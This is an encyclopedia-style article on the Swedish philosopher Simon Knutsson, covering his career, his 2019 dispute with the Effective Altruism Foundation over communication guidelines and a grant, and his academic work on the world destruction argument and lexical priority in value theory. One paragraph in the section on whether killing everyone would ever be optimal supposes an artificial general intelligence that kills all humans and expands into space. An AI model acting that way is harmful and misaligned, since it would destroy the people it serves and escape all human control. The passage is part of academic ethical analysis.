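# Simon Knutsson: career, writings and views on suffering, value and risk

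## Education, posts and the break with the Foundational Research Institute

Simon Knutsson is a Swedish philosopher who writes about how bad suffering is, whether happiness can make up for it, and how much priority people should give to reducing it. He is best known for a 2019 journal article on an old objection to one moral theory, that it would require a person to destroy the world if they could. He has also evaluated charities, led Sweden's animal party and done research at the Foundational Research Institute, which is concerned with vast future suffering. He broke with the institute in 2019 in a dispute over how people should write about the future.

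His field is suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering. These views differ on whether happiness has value of its own. The simplest is negative utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available act results in a smaller sum of suffering (negative well-being). Traditional utilitarianism also counts happiness, so an act is right if and only if no available act results in a greater sum of positive minus negative well-being.

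Suppose one act would produce 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, and the only alternative would produce 3 of happiness and 1 of suffering. Traditional utilitarianism favours the first act because happiness minus suffering is higher (6 rather than 2), while negative utilitarianism favours the second because it produces less suffering.

In *All of Simon_Knutsson's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts on an online forum, Knutsson defines traditional utilitarianism in the same way. He adds that academic philosophers normally state such theories as applying to everyone, so a utilitarian is not just reporting a personal preference. Knutsson does not think of himself as a moral realist, someone who holds that moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. When he states a criterion of right action, he may be expressing his feelings or encouraging others to follow it,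 but he still means it to apply to everyone.

An s-risk is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. S-risks partly overlap with existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A quick extinction would be an existential catastrophe without vast suffering, while a future with vast suffering could still count as a success by other measures.

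### Career

Knutsson took a bachelor's degree and two master's degrees, one in economics and one in philosophy, at the University of Gothenburg. He also studied political science at master's level. In the essay *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them*, Knutsson (2019) recalls thinking around 2004 or 2005 that a person might do more for health by training doctors than by becoming one. He wanted to know what charities achieved, but mostly found figures on their administrative costs.

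In the summer of 2008, while interning with the United Nations in Stockholm, Knutsson heard a lecture in which the philosopher Peter Singer mentioned a new project called GiveWell. GiveWell researches charities and recommends those where it thinks donations do the most good. Knutsson contacted it that July, began volunteering soon afterwards and became a research analyst there in 2010. He recalls that it had a staff of four at the time.

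A few years later he became chair of the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses charities that work for animals. He then worked as a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a group that studied s-risks and later took the name Center on Long-Term Risk. He also led Djurens parti, the Swedish political party for animals. His essay gives no dates for these three posts. His website lists an e-mail interview about the party that he gave to Joel Kraft, a reporter at the Swedish news site Läget, and published in May 2017, but the interview does not establish when his leadership began or ended.

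He wrote his doctoral research proposal in April 2017. The London School of Economics and Stockholm University both admitted him, and he went to Stockholm. His Stockholm University page lists Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist as his supervisors, and his main interests as value theory, population ethics (how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist), normative ethics, logic and s-risks. The publications on the page run from a 2017 paper with Christian Munthe to a 2021 article on logic and value.

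Stockholm University still listed Knutsson as a PhD student in November 2025. On his website, as of October 2026, he wrote that he was "finishing up" his doctoral studies. There is no mention of a thesis defence on either page. He also works part-time for the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), where he writes particular texts and comments on those by staff. On his website he lists a past job as a business development associate at the investment company Latour, and some recent work as a carpenter, painter and warehouse worker.

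Much of the information about this career comes from Knutsson himself. The university's pages support the details of his doctoral study, supervisors and publications. His essay and website are the sources for his Gothenburg degrees, his posts at GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators, FRI, Latour and CRS, and his leadership of Djurens parti.

### The guidelines of 2019

FRI was part of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find the ways of doing the most good, using evidence and argument. Many of them think the long-term future matters most, but they disagree about how to make it go well. Most of this group prioritize avoiding extinction so that many happy generations can follow, while EAF prioritized preventing s-risks.

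In March 2019 four people at EAF and FRI wrote advice on how to discuss these questions in public. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, said that they wanted to avoid inspiring violence. They described a combination of three beliefs that they considered dangerous:

- The future will probably contain more disvalue than value.
- One should always maximise expected value from one's own narrow perspective, even against common-sense morality and the views of most other people.
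- One should take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Someone who held all three beliefs might try to cause human extinction or obstruct people working to prevent it. EAF already discouraged the second belief. Vollmer and colleagues considered the third a core idea of effective altruism and did not want to discourage it in general. They therefore proposed advocating less for the first, and recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall".

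The advice covered blogs, social media, talks and scholarly publications. If a text focused on the option of destroying the world, Vollmer and colleagues encouraged the writer to reconsider publishing it, though researchers could still circulate such work privately as files. The page with this advice links to Knutsson's article on the world destruction argument. Vollmer and colleagues also said that writers who wanted to address the fundamental questions anyway should go "beyond academic norms" to present the best arguments on the other side.

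Vollmer and colleagues did not ask anyone to lie or distort their views, and they wanted writers who could not reconcile cooperation with honesty to choose honesty. They knew of no specific instance of wrongful aggression. Part of their case was the practical argument that an attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire and could increase suffering, and that people who work on s-risks would lose allies, recruits and donors as a result.

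This argument is about what some readers might do because of a belief, which could still be true. Vollmer and colleagues did remark that most researchers focused on suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. But their recommendation does not depend on that expectation, and a philosopher who studies whether the future will be good or bad overall could hardly follow the recommendation without giving up part of the subject.

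Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a companion document for people who write about extinction, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019). He asked them to acknowledge that a surviving humanity might still face a future with great suffering, and to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average. He also asked them to discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms where it seemed helpful and the audience was receptive, and to consider asking someone familiar with s-risks to comment on major works. Beckstead, too, put truth ahead of cooperation where the two conflicted, and did not want anyone to cite work that they thought undeserving. Several leading organisations in the movement endorsed the document, as did the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill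 and Toby Ord.

### Knutsson's objection

Stefan Torges, co-executive director of EAF, showed both documents on 18 July 2019 to Knutsson, who by then worked at Stockholm University. Knutsson understood from Torges that EAF's guidelines bound people it employed or funded, and that EAF also meant them for independent researchers and university staff. He criticised them to all four authors and declined to endorse them, in part because he thought a university employee should not endorse them.

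According to Knutsson, Torges asked him on 26 July whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of the world destruction article, which a journal had just accepted. Knutsson said no, and Torges let the matter drop. On 29 July Knutsson proposed that FRI take him off its website, which it did. He published his essay on 16 October.

Knutsson objected above all to coordination out of public view. He thought that people with money and connections were influencing which ideas about ethics others wrote about, that readers had no way of knowing this, and that it conflicted with the scientific ideal of setting ideas against one another. He did not object to a warning to write carefully so that no extremist takes a text as a reason to kill. But he did not believe that fear of violence was the whole explanation, because several of the people who endorsed Beckstead's document had themselves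 promoted utilitarian or similar theories, which critics have long said can also approve of killing. He attributed no malice to anyone at EAF or FRI, and described Torges as someone who wanted to help those who suffer.

The July text is missing from the public record, which makes the quarrel harder to judge. Knutsson kept only a version from 10 September, which he believed EAF had revised after his criticism and may have softened. EAF declined to give him the July version.

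The essay also criticises reading lists, including a model syllabus for university teachers compiled by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a central organisation in the movement. Its unit on the far future contained seven texts, three of them by the centre's trustees. Knutsson pointed out that it left out pessimistic writers on population ethics such as David Benatar, Christoph Fehige and Clark Wolf.

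### The grant

The foundation Good Ventures lists a $1,000,000 grant to EAF, awarded in July 2019, the month Knutsson saw the guidelines. Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, describes it as two years of support for research and general operations and names Beckstead as one of the two grant investigators.

Knutsson asked whether the money served partly to silence pessimistic views about ethics or value. This is his inference from the timing, Beckstead's double role and two conversations. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that the grant might not have come without the guidelines. He also says that someone told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding himself if he followed the guidelines. Only Knutsson has described these conversations.

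The published documents support a weaker connection. Open Philanthropy wrote that suffering-focused work of this speculative kind "needs to be communicated about carefully" and could otherwise be counterproductive. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and others to put more emphasis on aims shared by people with different values. Vollmer and colleagues listed better access to large donors among the benefits they expected from cooperation. So the funder cared how EAF communicated, and EAF expected careful communication to help it raise money. None of this establishes that Open Philanthropy made the grant conditional on the guidelines, let alone on anyone's silence about a moral view, since a funder worried only about extremists could have written the same grant page.

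Knutsson put the question directly. In *E-mail exchange with the Open Philanthropy Project*, Knutsson (2019) reproduces his messages of October and November. He asked:

- whether the grant depended, explicitly or implicitly, on EAF writing or distributing guidelines;
- whether anyone at Open Philanthropy had told EAF that guidelines would make a grant likelier or larger;
- whether Beckstead had influenced the text, and if so whether he did it as part of his job;
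- whether Open Philanthropy had tried to influence what other grant recipients said about ethics or the future.

A communications officer answered that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its grant page, which addresses none of these points. Torges received similar questions, including whether Beckstead had wanted the guidelines to recommend his own dissertation. Knutsson (2019) writes in *Message exchange with EAF* that Torges first replied that he could not share further information and then that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson summarised both organisations' replies because neither had told him whether he could publish them. The refusals neither strengthen nor weaken his inference, since an organisation may decline to discuss a grant for many reasons.

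### Replies to the essay

On 17 October 2019, the user utilitarian01 posted a link to the essay on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Most responses in the thread, *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, were critical. Peter Hurford, a member of the movement who said he would welcome good criticism of it, thought it very reasonable to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world. He also thought it normal to compile a syllabus from one's own writings and those of people who agree. An anonymous commenter who claimed to be an academic disagreed about the syllabus, saying that the standard practice is to represent fairly the views one rejects.

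Critics in the thread also complained that Knutsson had barely tried to verify his claims, had not given the people he accused a chance to respond, and had published private correspondence. One critic thought a better-researched piece a third as long could have been valuable. These complaints have some merit, and Knutsson partly conceded them in later versions of the essay. He explained that he had not expected an honest conversation with many of the people concerned, and that in 2018 he had shown an earlier and quite different draft to some of them, including the four who wrote EAF's guidelines. The complaints do not undermine his central evidence, because the guidelines exist and their content is roughly what he reported.

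EAF gave its own account that December in its annual update, written by Jonas Vollmer, its co-executive director and one of the four who had written the guidelines. *Effective Altruism Foundation: Plans for 2020* does not mention Knutsson by name. It describes the two sets of guidelines as a joint effort with Beckstead to bring two parts of the movement closer together, which partly answers one of Knutsson's questions. EAF expected its own set to reduce the risk of violence and increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it cited the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. Under mistakes, EAF wrote that it had not sought feedback systematically enough and should have published the full text sooner. It now made both documents public.

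A commenter under the update questioned whether the bargain was fair. The commenter argued that people who want a large and happy future already have reason to care about s-risks and can easily mention them, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. EAF replied that the two documents' recommendations were much the same, that balanced arguments would persuade more people in the movement, and that it would review the arrangement at the end of 2020. The commenter accepted that the exchange might be fair, but still saw a difference in what each side had to do, and asked about two harder cases. EAF answered briefly that arguing for other priorities over preventing extinction seemed fine, but that advocating voluntary human extinction "might inspire riskier content", depending on the framing and context.

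## The 2019 article on the world destruction argument

The world destruction argument is the objection that negative utilitarianism implies it would be right to kill everyone if one could. Many philosophers have treated it as a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarianism faces similar objections that are at least as strong.

### The objection from 1955 to 2013

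*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) traces the objection to 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it against his own moral view. Hedenius was a consequentialist, meaning that he judged acts by their results, but he was not strictly a utilitarian because he valued things other than well-being. He gave weight to both happiness and suffering, but could not see that any amount of good would counterbalance the worst evils.

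The English version came three years later, in response to Karl Popper, who had proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) named this principle and imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and under negative utilitarianism the ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought this would plainly be wicked. He argued that a traditional utilitarian could agree by pointing to the happiness many of the victims would have had.

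Popper had proposed two other principles alongside this one, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, and the ruler might violate both. Smart replied that anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously would let it override them. His brother, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, repeated the objection in 1973, but in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) he thought it uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian in his brother's sense.

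Knutsson lists Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist among the later philosophers who endorsed the objection. They did so in 1995 and later supervised his doctoral studies. They counted themselves in "the negative utilitarian family" because they gave suffering more weight than happiness, though they still gave happiness some weight. Knutsson singles out Bykvist among the people he thanks for comments on the article.

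Toby Ord's version of the argument prompted Knutsson to write. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord (2013) addressed friends in the effective altruism movement who found the theory attractive. He called it a "non-starter" among mainstream philosophers. He wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because this would involve little suffering compared with everyday life. Ord described himself as very sympathetic to utilitarianism and objected only to treating suffering and happiness differently.

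### The reply to Ord

Knutsson published a reply in June 2016 and revised it substantially until July 2018. He complained that Ord made strong claims without caveats and without pointing readers to work that challenged them. (A defender of Ord later answered in an online discussion that the essay was an informal piece, to which academic standards did not apply.)

One such claim was that, to Ord's knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson named several who had supported it or a similar view, including J. W. N. Watkins, Clark Wolf and Thomas Metzinger. Magnus Vinding used the same list in a 2022 critique of Ord for the Center for Reducing Suffering. The list counts against Ord's claim because his essay covers both strict and weaker forms of the theory. It is poorer evidence of support for the strict form, since some of the people listed gave happiness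 some weight. Knutsson acknowledged that Ord might have meant only the strict form.

On world destruction, Knutsson turned to the replacement argument, the objection that traditional utilitarianism would approve of killing everyone if beings with at least as much total well-being took their place. The philosopher Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers rejected total utilitarianism partly for this reason. The 2019 article grew out of Knutsson's question about why Ord thought his own theory could be better defended against such objections.

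Ord's main argument concerns trading suffering for happiness, not killing. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in order to gain 10 units of happiness, where units measure the effect on a person's well-being. Everyone would gain 5 units overall. But if happiness counts morally for only a tenth as much as suffering, the trade scores 1 minus 5, or −4, and is wrong. Ord concluded that negative utilitarianism can require what is worse for everyone. His everyday examples of such trades included going to the gym and sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time.

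Knutsson replied that these examples either involve no suffering or prevent more of it later. He offered a clearer example, in which someone lets a medical company make them briefly ill for a fee, then spends the money on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. A negative utilitarian would call this trade unwise, and Knutsson thought that judgment reasonable.

He also described two positions that avoid Ord's argument. One is that nothing has value for an individual, so there are only facts about people's minds and moral judgements about those facts. The other is that a given amount of suffering is worse for a person than the same amount of happiness is good, in which case the trade may not benefit anyone. This second position seems to require measuring amounts of happiness and suffering separately from their value, and Knutsson tended to agree with Ord that it is unclear how to put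 happiness and suffering on one scale.

### The thesis and the five arguments

Knutsson began the article while employed by FRI and posted a first draft in September 2017 (Knutsson, 2017). The philosophy journal *Inquiry* accepted it in July 2019 and published it online at the end of August. He argues that the world destruction argument is no reason to reject negative utilitarianism in favour of traditional utilitarianism, because similar arguments against traditional utilitarianism are at least as persuasive. He expects the same to hold for related theories such as prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Philosophers who prefer one of these theories must therefore rely on some other argument, or explain why their theory is less vulnerable to such arguments.

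Knutsson limits the discussion to killing and mostly sets aside the more general complaint that negative utilitarianism gives suffering too much weight. He thinks the world destruction objection has done so much damage because it portrays the negative utilitarian as a dangerous fanatic.

He uses "elimination argument" for any objection that a moral theory would approve of killing everyone, with or without replacement, and he collects five from earlier writers. Two of them target negative utilitarianism:

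- **Elimination.** Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth.
- **Paradise with Suffering.** The world has become a paradise, but some suffering would remain in it, perhaps only mild and brief. Someone can kill everyone there instantly and painlessly.

The other three target traditional utilitarianism:

- **Traditional Utilitarian Elimination.** If humans or other sentient beings survive, the future will contain more negative than positive well-being. Someone can painlessly kill them all.
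- **Suboptimal Earth.** Someone can kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines, and total well-being will be higher as a result, perhaps only slightly.
- **Suboptimal Paradise.** The world is a paradise without any suffering. Someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have more well-being in total, perhaps only slightly more.

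In each case the theory implies that the killing would be right. J. J. C. Smart had written that a classical utilitarian could want to destroy the world only if he were a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who believed that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson disagrees, and argues that even if everyone alive today were happy, traditional utilitarianism would imply that killing them was right if the future without them would have a higher total of well-being.

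The following example uses invented numbers, not Knutsson's. Someone must choose among three outcomes, and any killing is instant and painless.

| Outcome | Positive well-being | Negative well-being | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone continues | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| New beings replace everyone | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| All life ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Traditional utilitarianism implies that replacement is right, because 120 is the highest total. Negative utilitarianism implies that ending all life is right, because 0 is the smallest sum of suffering. Both theories imply that it is wrong to let everyone continue.

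The result depends on which options are available. If the only choice is between continuing and replacement, negative utilitarianism implies that everyone should continue (40 units of suffering against 80), while traditional utilitarianism still implies killing and replacing them. If the only choice is between continuing and ending all life, only traditional utilitarianism favours continuing (60 against 0). If continuing meant 100 units of positive and 130 of negative well-being, both theories would favour ending all life over continuing.

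### Whether the implication is as bad as it looks

Utilitarians have long had to answer smaller cases of the same kind, such as the doctor who kills one patient to give the organs to five others. Knutsson asks whether any of three usual defences works better for traditional utilitarianism than for negative utilitarianism.

One defence is to accept the implication but argue that it is not so objectionable, because traditional utilitarianism approves of killing everyone only in some situations. Knutsson answers that the same is true of negative utilitarianism, and that in some situations only traditional utilitarianism approves, such as when killing and replacing everyone would increase both happiness and suffering. A traditional utilitarian might then say that their theory approves in fewer situations, but that claim would first require an explanation of how to count possible situations.

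Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism by arguing that the loss would not be great, because sentient beings on Earth fare terribly overall. He cites two experts, F. Bailey Norwood and Sara Shields, who rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. Norwood and Shields respectively gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, beef cattle 6 and 2, and chickens raised for meat 3 and −8. Knutsson describes the ratings as judgement calls and thinks they are too optimistic, especially Norwood's. He expects that wild animals mostly fare badly too, because many species have large numbers of offspring that die young.

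This argument separates the two theories less than it might seem to. If life on Earth is bad overall and will stay bad, traditional utilitarianism also implies that ending it would be right, unless a better replacement is available. The argument also does not help with Paradise with Suffering, where by assumption almost nobody suffers.

Another way to make the implication easier to accept is to describe the future. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, has written warmly of better beings replacing humanity, ending with a universe full of blissful robots. Knutsson knows of no place where Tännsjö recommends killing everyone to make room for them. A negative utilitarian can likewise describe future torture. In an appendix that he cut from the published article, Knutsson also considers whether moral intuitions about such cases are reliable, since people may not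 grasp how happy or numerous the replacements would be, or how much suffering the future could contain.

Knutsson relies most on the point that killing to prevent something bad is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples are putting down an injured animal, a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill, and killing in war to prevent more violence. Creating happier beings does not seem to him enough to justify killing. He adds that, in his view, there is no positive well-being to create, though a negative utilitarian need not agree.

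Knutsson's examples do not support such a general claim. The injured animal benefits from its own death, and the gunman is the source of the danger. Most of the people who would die in Elimination are neither beyond help nor a threat to anyone, and many want to live. A doctor who kills one patient to save five also kills to prevent something bad, and most people find that case appalling. So some further fact about the one who dies seems to excuse the killings in Knutsson's examples.

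It is more plausible to claim only that killing beings to prevent extreme suffering is less objectionable than killing the same beings so that happier ones can exist. This favours negative utilitarianism where the suffering is extreme, but not in Paradise with Suffering, where the killing prevents only mild, brief suffering. Knutsson does not compare that case directly with Suboptimal Paradise. Some readers will find Paradise with Suffering worse because the killing leaves an empty world, while others will think that the happiness of the replacements in Suboptimal Paradise does little for those killed. His thesis can still hold, because it requires only that traditional utilitarianism does no better. His further verdict that traditional utilitarianism has the more objectionable implications has weaker support.

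### Whether killing everyone would ever be optimal

A different defence is that the killing would not have the best results in real life. This depends on whether anyone will ever be in a position where killing everyone is both possible and optimal. Knutsson thinks this is roughly as likely on one theory as on the other, but he argues only that the answer is not obvious and that a critic who thinks negative utilitarianism is worse off here has to explain why.

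Some of his reasons apply equally to both theories. People with unusual aims have strong tactical reasons to compromise and respect what others want, if only to protect their most important goals. He also argues from decision theory that if one agent decides to kill everyone, that is some evidence that similar agents elsewhere in a very large universe will also do things the first agent would deplore. The evidence may be slight, but with enough such agents and high enough stakes, it could make the killing a bad choice on either theory.

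Other reasons apply to negative utilitarianism in particular. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals that suffer, and nobody left who might help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again. Humans who settle space might reduce suffering there, or cause less of it than other civilisations would. On the other side, Knutsson says that extinction would stop humans from spreading suffering beyond Earth, and that a new civilisation might not have time to develop before the planet became uninhabitable.

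Knutsson separately discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least human-level ability across a wide range of areas. Such a system might kill all humans and then expand into space to gather resources for its goals, creating far more sentient beings than it had destroyed. Suffering could then be astronomically greater than before, which gives negative utilitarians a reason not to cause extinction with AI. Traditional utilitarians also have reason to be careful, because a failure could prevent vast happiness or create vast suffering. Knutsson thinks a peaceful approach to AI is plausibly best on traditional utilitarian grounds. He leaves open whether someone might one day be confident enough in an AI's values for either theory to imply the opposite.

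These considerations make it harder to portray negative utilitarians as people who would destroy the world if they could. They do not answer Smart's objection, because he assumed that the weapon would work and that using it would reduce suffering. Anyone who thinks a moral theory must give acceptable answers in imaginary cases will still see Smart's case as a problem for negative utilitarianism and, by the same standard, Suboptimal Paradise as a problem for traditional utilitarianism.

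### Whether people should think as utilitarians

The last defence comes from indirect utilitarianism, which R. M. Hare advocated. On this view, an act is right only if it has the best results, but people usually achieve better results by following ordinary moral rules and developing good character than by calculating. A good person would therefore have dispositions that prevented them from killing everyone.

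Knutsson rejects this defence for both theories. It does not change what makes an act right, so killing everyone could still be right even if no decent person would do it. The best dispositions also vary from person to person, and for a president or dictator they might include being prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances. Many indirect utilitarians accept that people should sometimes calculate consequences, and a decision about the fate of all sentient life is a strong candidate for this. Both sides can equally use whatever remains of the defence. If other people would notice and distrust someone open to mass killing, that person would become worse at reducing suffering as well as at promoting happiness.

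### The limits of a comparative argument

Knutsson's thesis concerns the choice between theories in the same family. It does not establish that negative utilitarianism is true, or even acceptable, since two theories can both be wrong for the same reason. In an online discussion of the argument, one commenter explained that Knutsson does not claim the replacement argument refutes traditional utilitarianism, and the person who had posted the summary agreed.

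The thesis also doesn't affect critics who reject both theories. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed, whatever the consequences, can consistently use the world destruction argument against negative utilitarianism and the replacement argument against traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson tries to extend his point to some mixed theories. He imagines one that values beauty as well as well-being and treats courage as a virtue, and notes that it might still approve of replacing the world with a happier and more beautiful one if the agent could do so courageously. But that theory has no rule against killing, and a theory with such a rule would avoid the problem.

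Traditional utilitarians can drop the world destruction argument and keep their other objections to negative utilitarianism. These include Ord's argument about trades that benefit everyone, and the objection that negative utilitarianism gives no reason to make people happier even when doing so requires no sacrifice. Knutsson suggests that similar replies would work against these objections. For example, in real life, making people happier always involves a sacrifice, because the same effort could have gone into trying to prevent severe suffering.

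### Responses since 2019

Some philosophers have continued to debate Smart's original objection. Dimakopoulos (2021) critically assessed it in Greek in *Benevolens vastator mundi*. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tried to avoid it by replacing a value theory based on pleasure and pain with one based on needs. Knutsson instead leaves negative utilitarianism as it is and asks whether its rivals do any better.

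Tabatabaei (2026), in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*, cites Knutsson's article for the name of the argument and sides with Smart. Defenders of negative utilitarianism have said that planning an extinction would cause great distress, that reducing suffering is different from eliminating it, and that life might evolve again. Tabatabaei answers that these replies rely on practical obstacles or on a false distinction, since eliminating suffering is the furthest one can go in reducing it. He also argues that caring only about suffering can lead people in stages towards destruction. His examples include parents who kill their children to spare them future misery, and the mass deaths at Jonestown and in Heaven's Gate. He proposes adding a right to life and other principles to negative utilitarianism.

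The examples are evidence that people sometimes kill to end suffering. They are poor evidence about negative utilitarianism, because religious and political beliefs shaped both groups and Tabatabaei does not show that either held the theory. Tabatabaei himself explains that Popper proposed reducing suffering partly because he feared that utopian politicians would justify tyranny in the name of maximum happiness. If the risk of misuse counts against negative utilitarianism, it also counts against utilitarianism that aims to maximize happiness, which is the kind of parity that Knutsson argues for.

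In a draft paper, *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) largely accepts this parity but poses a more direct challenge. He grants that many well-known counterexamples to negative utilitarianism have analogues for classical utilitarianism, his name for the traditional theory, and so have "little force" in a comparison of the two. He looks for one without an analogue. In the first of two outcomes, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person has a century of torture and everyone else has a century with neither pleasure nor pain. If the torture is as bad as ten million pinpricks, negative utilitarianism implies choosing the torture in any population of more than ten million. Nobody dies in this example, and Gustafsson thinks the blissful outcome is overwhelmingly in everyone's interest.

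Vinding answered him in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. Knutsson works part-time for the organisation and commented on the text, so the reply is not an independent defence. Vinding points out that some suffering-focused views avoid the counterexample because they hold that no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture. He also constructs a case against classical utilitarianism, which involves a choice between two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century without pleasure or pain. In the second, one person has a century of torture, while everyone else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and one additional tiny pleasure. For everyone except the first person, the 50 years of torture and 50 years of pleasure cancel out. In a large enough population, the tiny pleasures therefore outweigh the one person's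 century of torture, and classical utilitarianism implies choosing the second outcome.

Vinding's case is horrifying, but whether it is a true analogue is disputable. A classical utilitarian can say that if the pleasure is as intense as the torture, almost everyone is slightly better off in the second outcome. Gustafsson had already replied this way to a milder version of the case, and Vinding objected that the reply assumes pleasure can outweigh pain. Vinding in turn appeals to views that few classical utilitarians would accept, on which a life without any pain is better than a blissful life with a single pinprick. The two sides disagree about whether pleasure can make up for pain within one person's life.

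## Value: sequence arguments and the denial of positive value

Vinding's reply to Gustafsson drew on views that no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture. Such views give torture lexical priority over pinpricks. One thing has lexical priority over another when no amount of the second can outweigh enough of the first. Knutsson explained the idea in an essay he posted on his website in November 2016, and a later journal article focused on the main objection to the idea.

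### Lexical priority

Philosophers have applied the idea to goods, to bads, and to bads compared with goods. W. D. Ross held that virtue is better than any amount of pleasure. Others have argued that torture is worse than any amount of mild headaches. Jamie Mayerfeld wrote that lifelong bliss for any number of other people cannot counterbalance the lifelong torture of one person. Knutsson finds it plausible that some bads have priority over milder bads and that some have priority over every kind of good. Someone who accepts that bads can have priority over goods can believe that happiness is valuable and still hold a suffering-focused view.

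Lexical priority can be strong or weak. If it is strong, even the smallest amount of torture is worse than any amount of headaches. If it is weak, this is true only of a large enough amount of torture. Knutsson notes that the amount needed could be as large as all the horrors in the world's war zones and torture chambers.

Lexical priority is compatible with adding up values. Suppose one scenario contains 2 instances of a severe bad and 4 of a mild one, written (−2, −4), and another contains 1 and 5, written (−1, −5). The first scenario is worse because −2 is lower than −1, and the mild bads matter only when the severe ones are equal in number. Alternatively, each additional headache might add less badness than the one before, so that the total approaches a limit that enough torture exceeds. Knutsson, however, doubts that anyone can add up value across individuals.

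Claims of lexical priority seem to rely on intuitions about very large numbers, and critics such as Alastair Norcross and John Broome distrust such intuitions. Derek Parfit, who defended lexical priority between goods, answered that people can understand a claim about every number without being able to imagine the numbers.

### The sequence argument

A sequence argument uses many small, plausible steps from a severe bad to a mild one, and is meant to show that enough of the mild bad is worse than the severe one. A short sequence might be torture, a terrible disease, a less serious disease, a severe headache, a moderate headache and a mild headache. A full version would have many more steps, so that neighbouring bads were almost alike.

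Knutsson's essay follows a version by Gustaf Arrhenius. If torture has lexical priority over mild headaches, there is a first bad down the sequence over which torture has priority. This bad is B, and the slightly worse bad just before it is A.

1. Some amount of torture is worse than any amount of B.
2. Torture does not have priority over A, so enough of A is at least as bad as that amount of torture.
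3. That much of A is therefore worse than any amount of B.

So A has lexical priority over B, although the two hardly differ. (If A is torture itself, this follows at once.) Arrhenius finds lexical priority between such similar things implausible, and concludes that the original claim about torture and headaches is too.

The argument assumes that the relation "at least as bad as" is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two amounts of bads, at least one is at least as bad as the other. Transitivity means that if a is at least as bad as b, and b is at least as bad as c, then a is at least as bad as c.

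Knutsson lists several replies. Wlodek Rabinowicz is not troubled by priority between neighbours. Dropping completeness weakens the conclusion to the claim that, for some amount of A, no amount of B is worse. Erik Carlson objects that if the argument assumes neighbours differ only slightly in value, it assumes what it should prove. Knutsson thinks Arrhenius should then try to restate the steps as small factual differences, but doubts that this would save the argument. Mozaffar Qizilbash appeals to vagueness: a serious illness may have priority over a non-serious one, but because "serious" has no sharp boundary, no illness need have priority over one that is slightly milder.

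Justin Klocksiem accepts a threshold between discomfort, such as a mosquito bite, and genuine pain, such as a broken bone, and holds that enough genuine pain is worse than any amount of discomfort. But two experiences on either side of the threshold could feel nearly the same, which is what makes the sequence argument persuasive. A defender of lexical priority would do better with an account in which the priority comes in gradually.

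### Degrees of truth

Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, investigated one such account. Most sequence arguments assume classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false. The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", is one standard reason to question that assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* discusses it as an application of logics with more than two truth values. In the logics Knutsson uses, truth comes in degrees from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). If Bob is losing his hair, "Bob is bald" might be true to degree 0.3, and slightly truer after he loses another hair. These degrees are not probabilities, because they can apply even when everyone knows exactly how much hair Bob has.

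In the same way, it could be partly true that one bad has lexical priority over another. (In an earlier research proposal on his website, Knutsson had leaned towards a more direct account of how comparisons of value can be indeterminate, instead of many-valued logic.)

In the article, published online in *Synthese* in September 2021, Knutsson grants the critic a form of completeness and examines whether the sequence argument is still valid. An argument is valid here if its conclusion is true to degree 1 whenever all its premises are. He also assumes that the degree to which a is worse than b and the degree to which b is at least as bad as a add up to 1.

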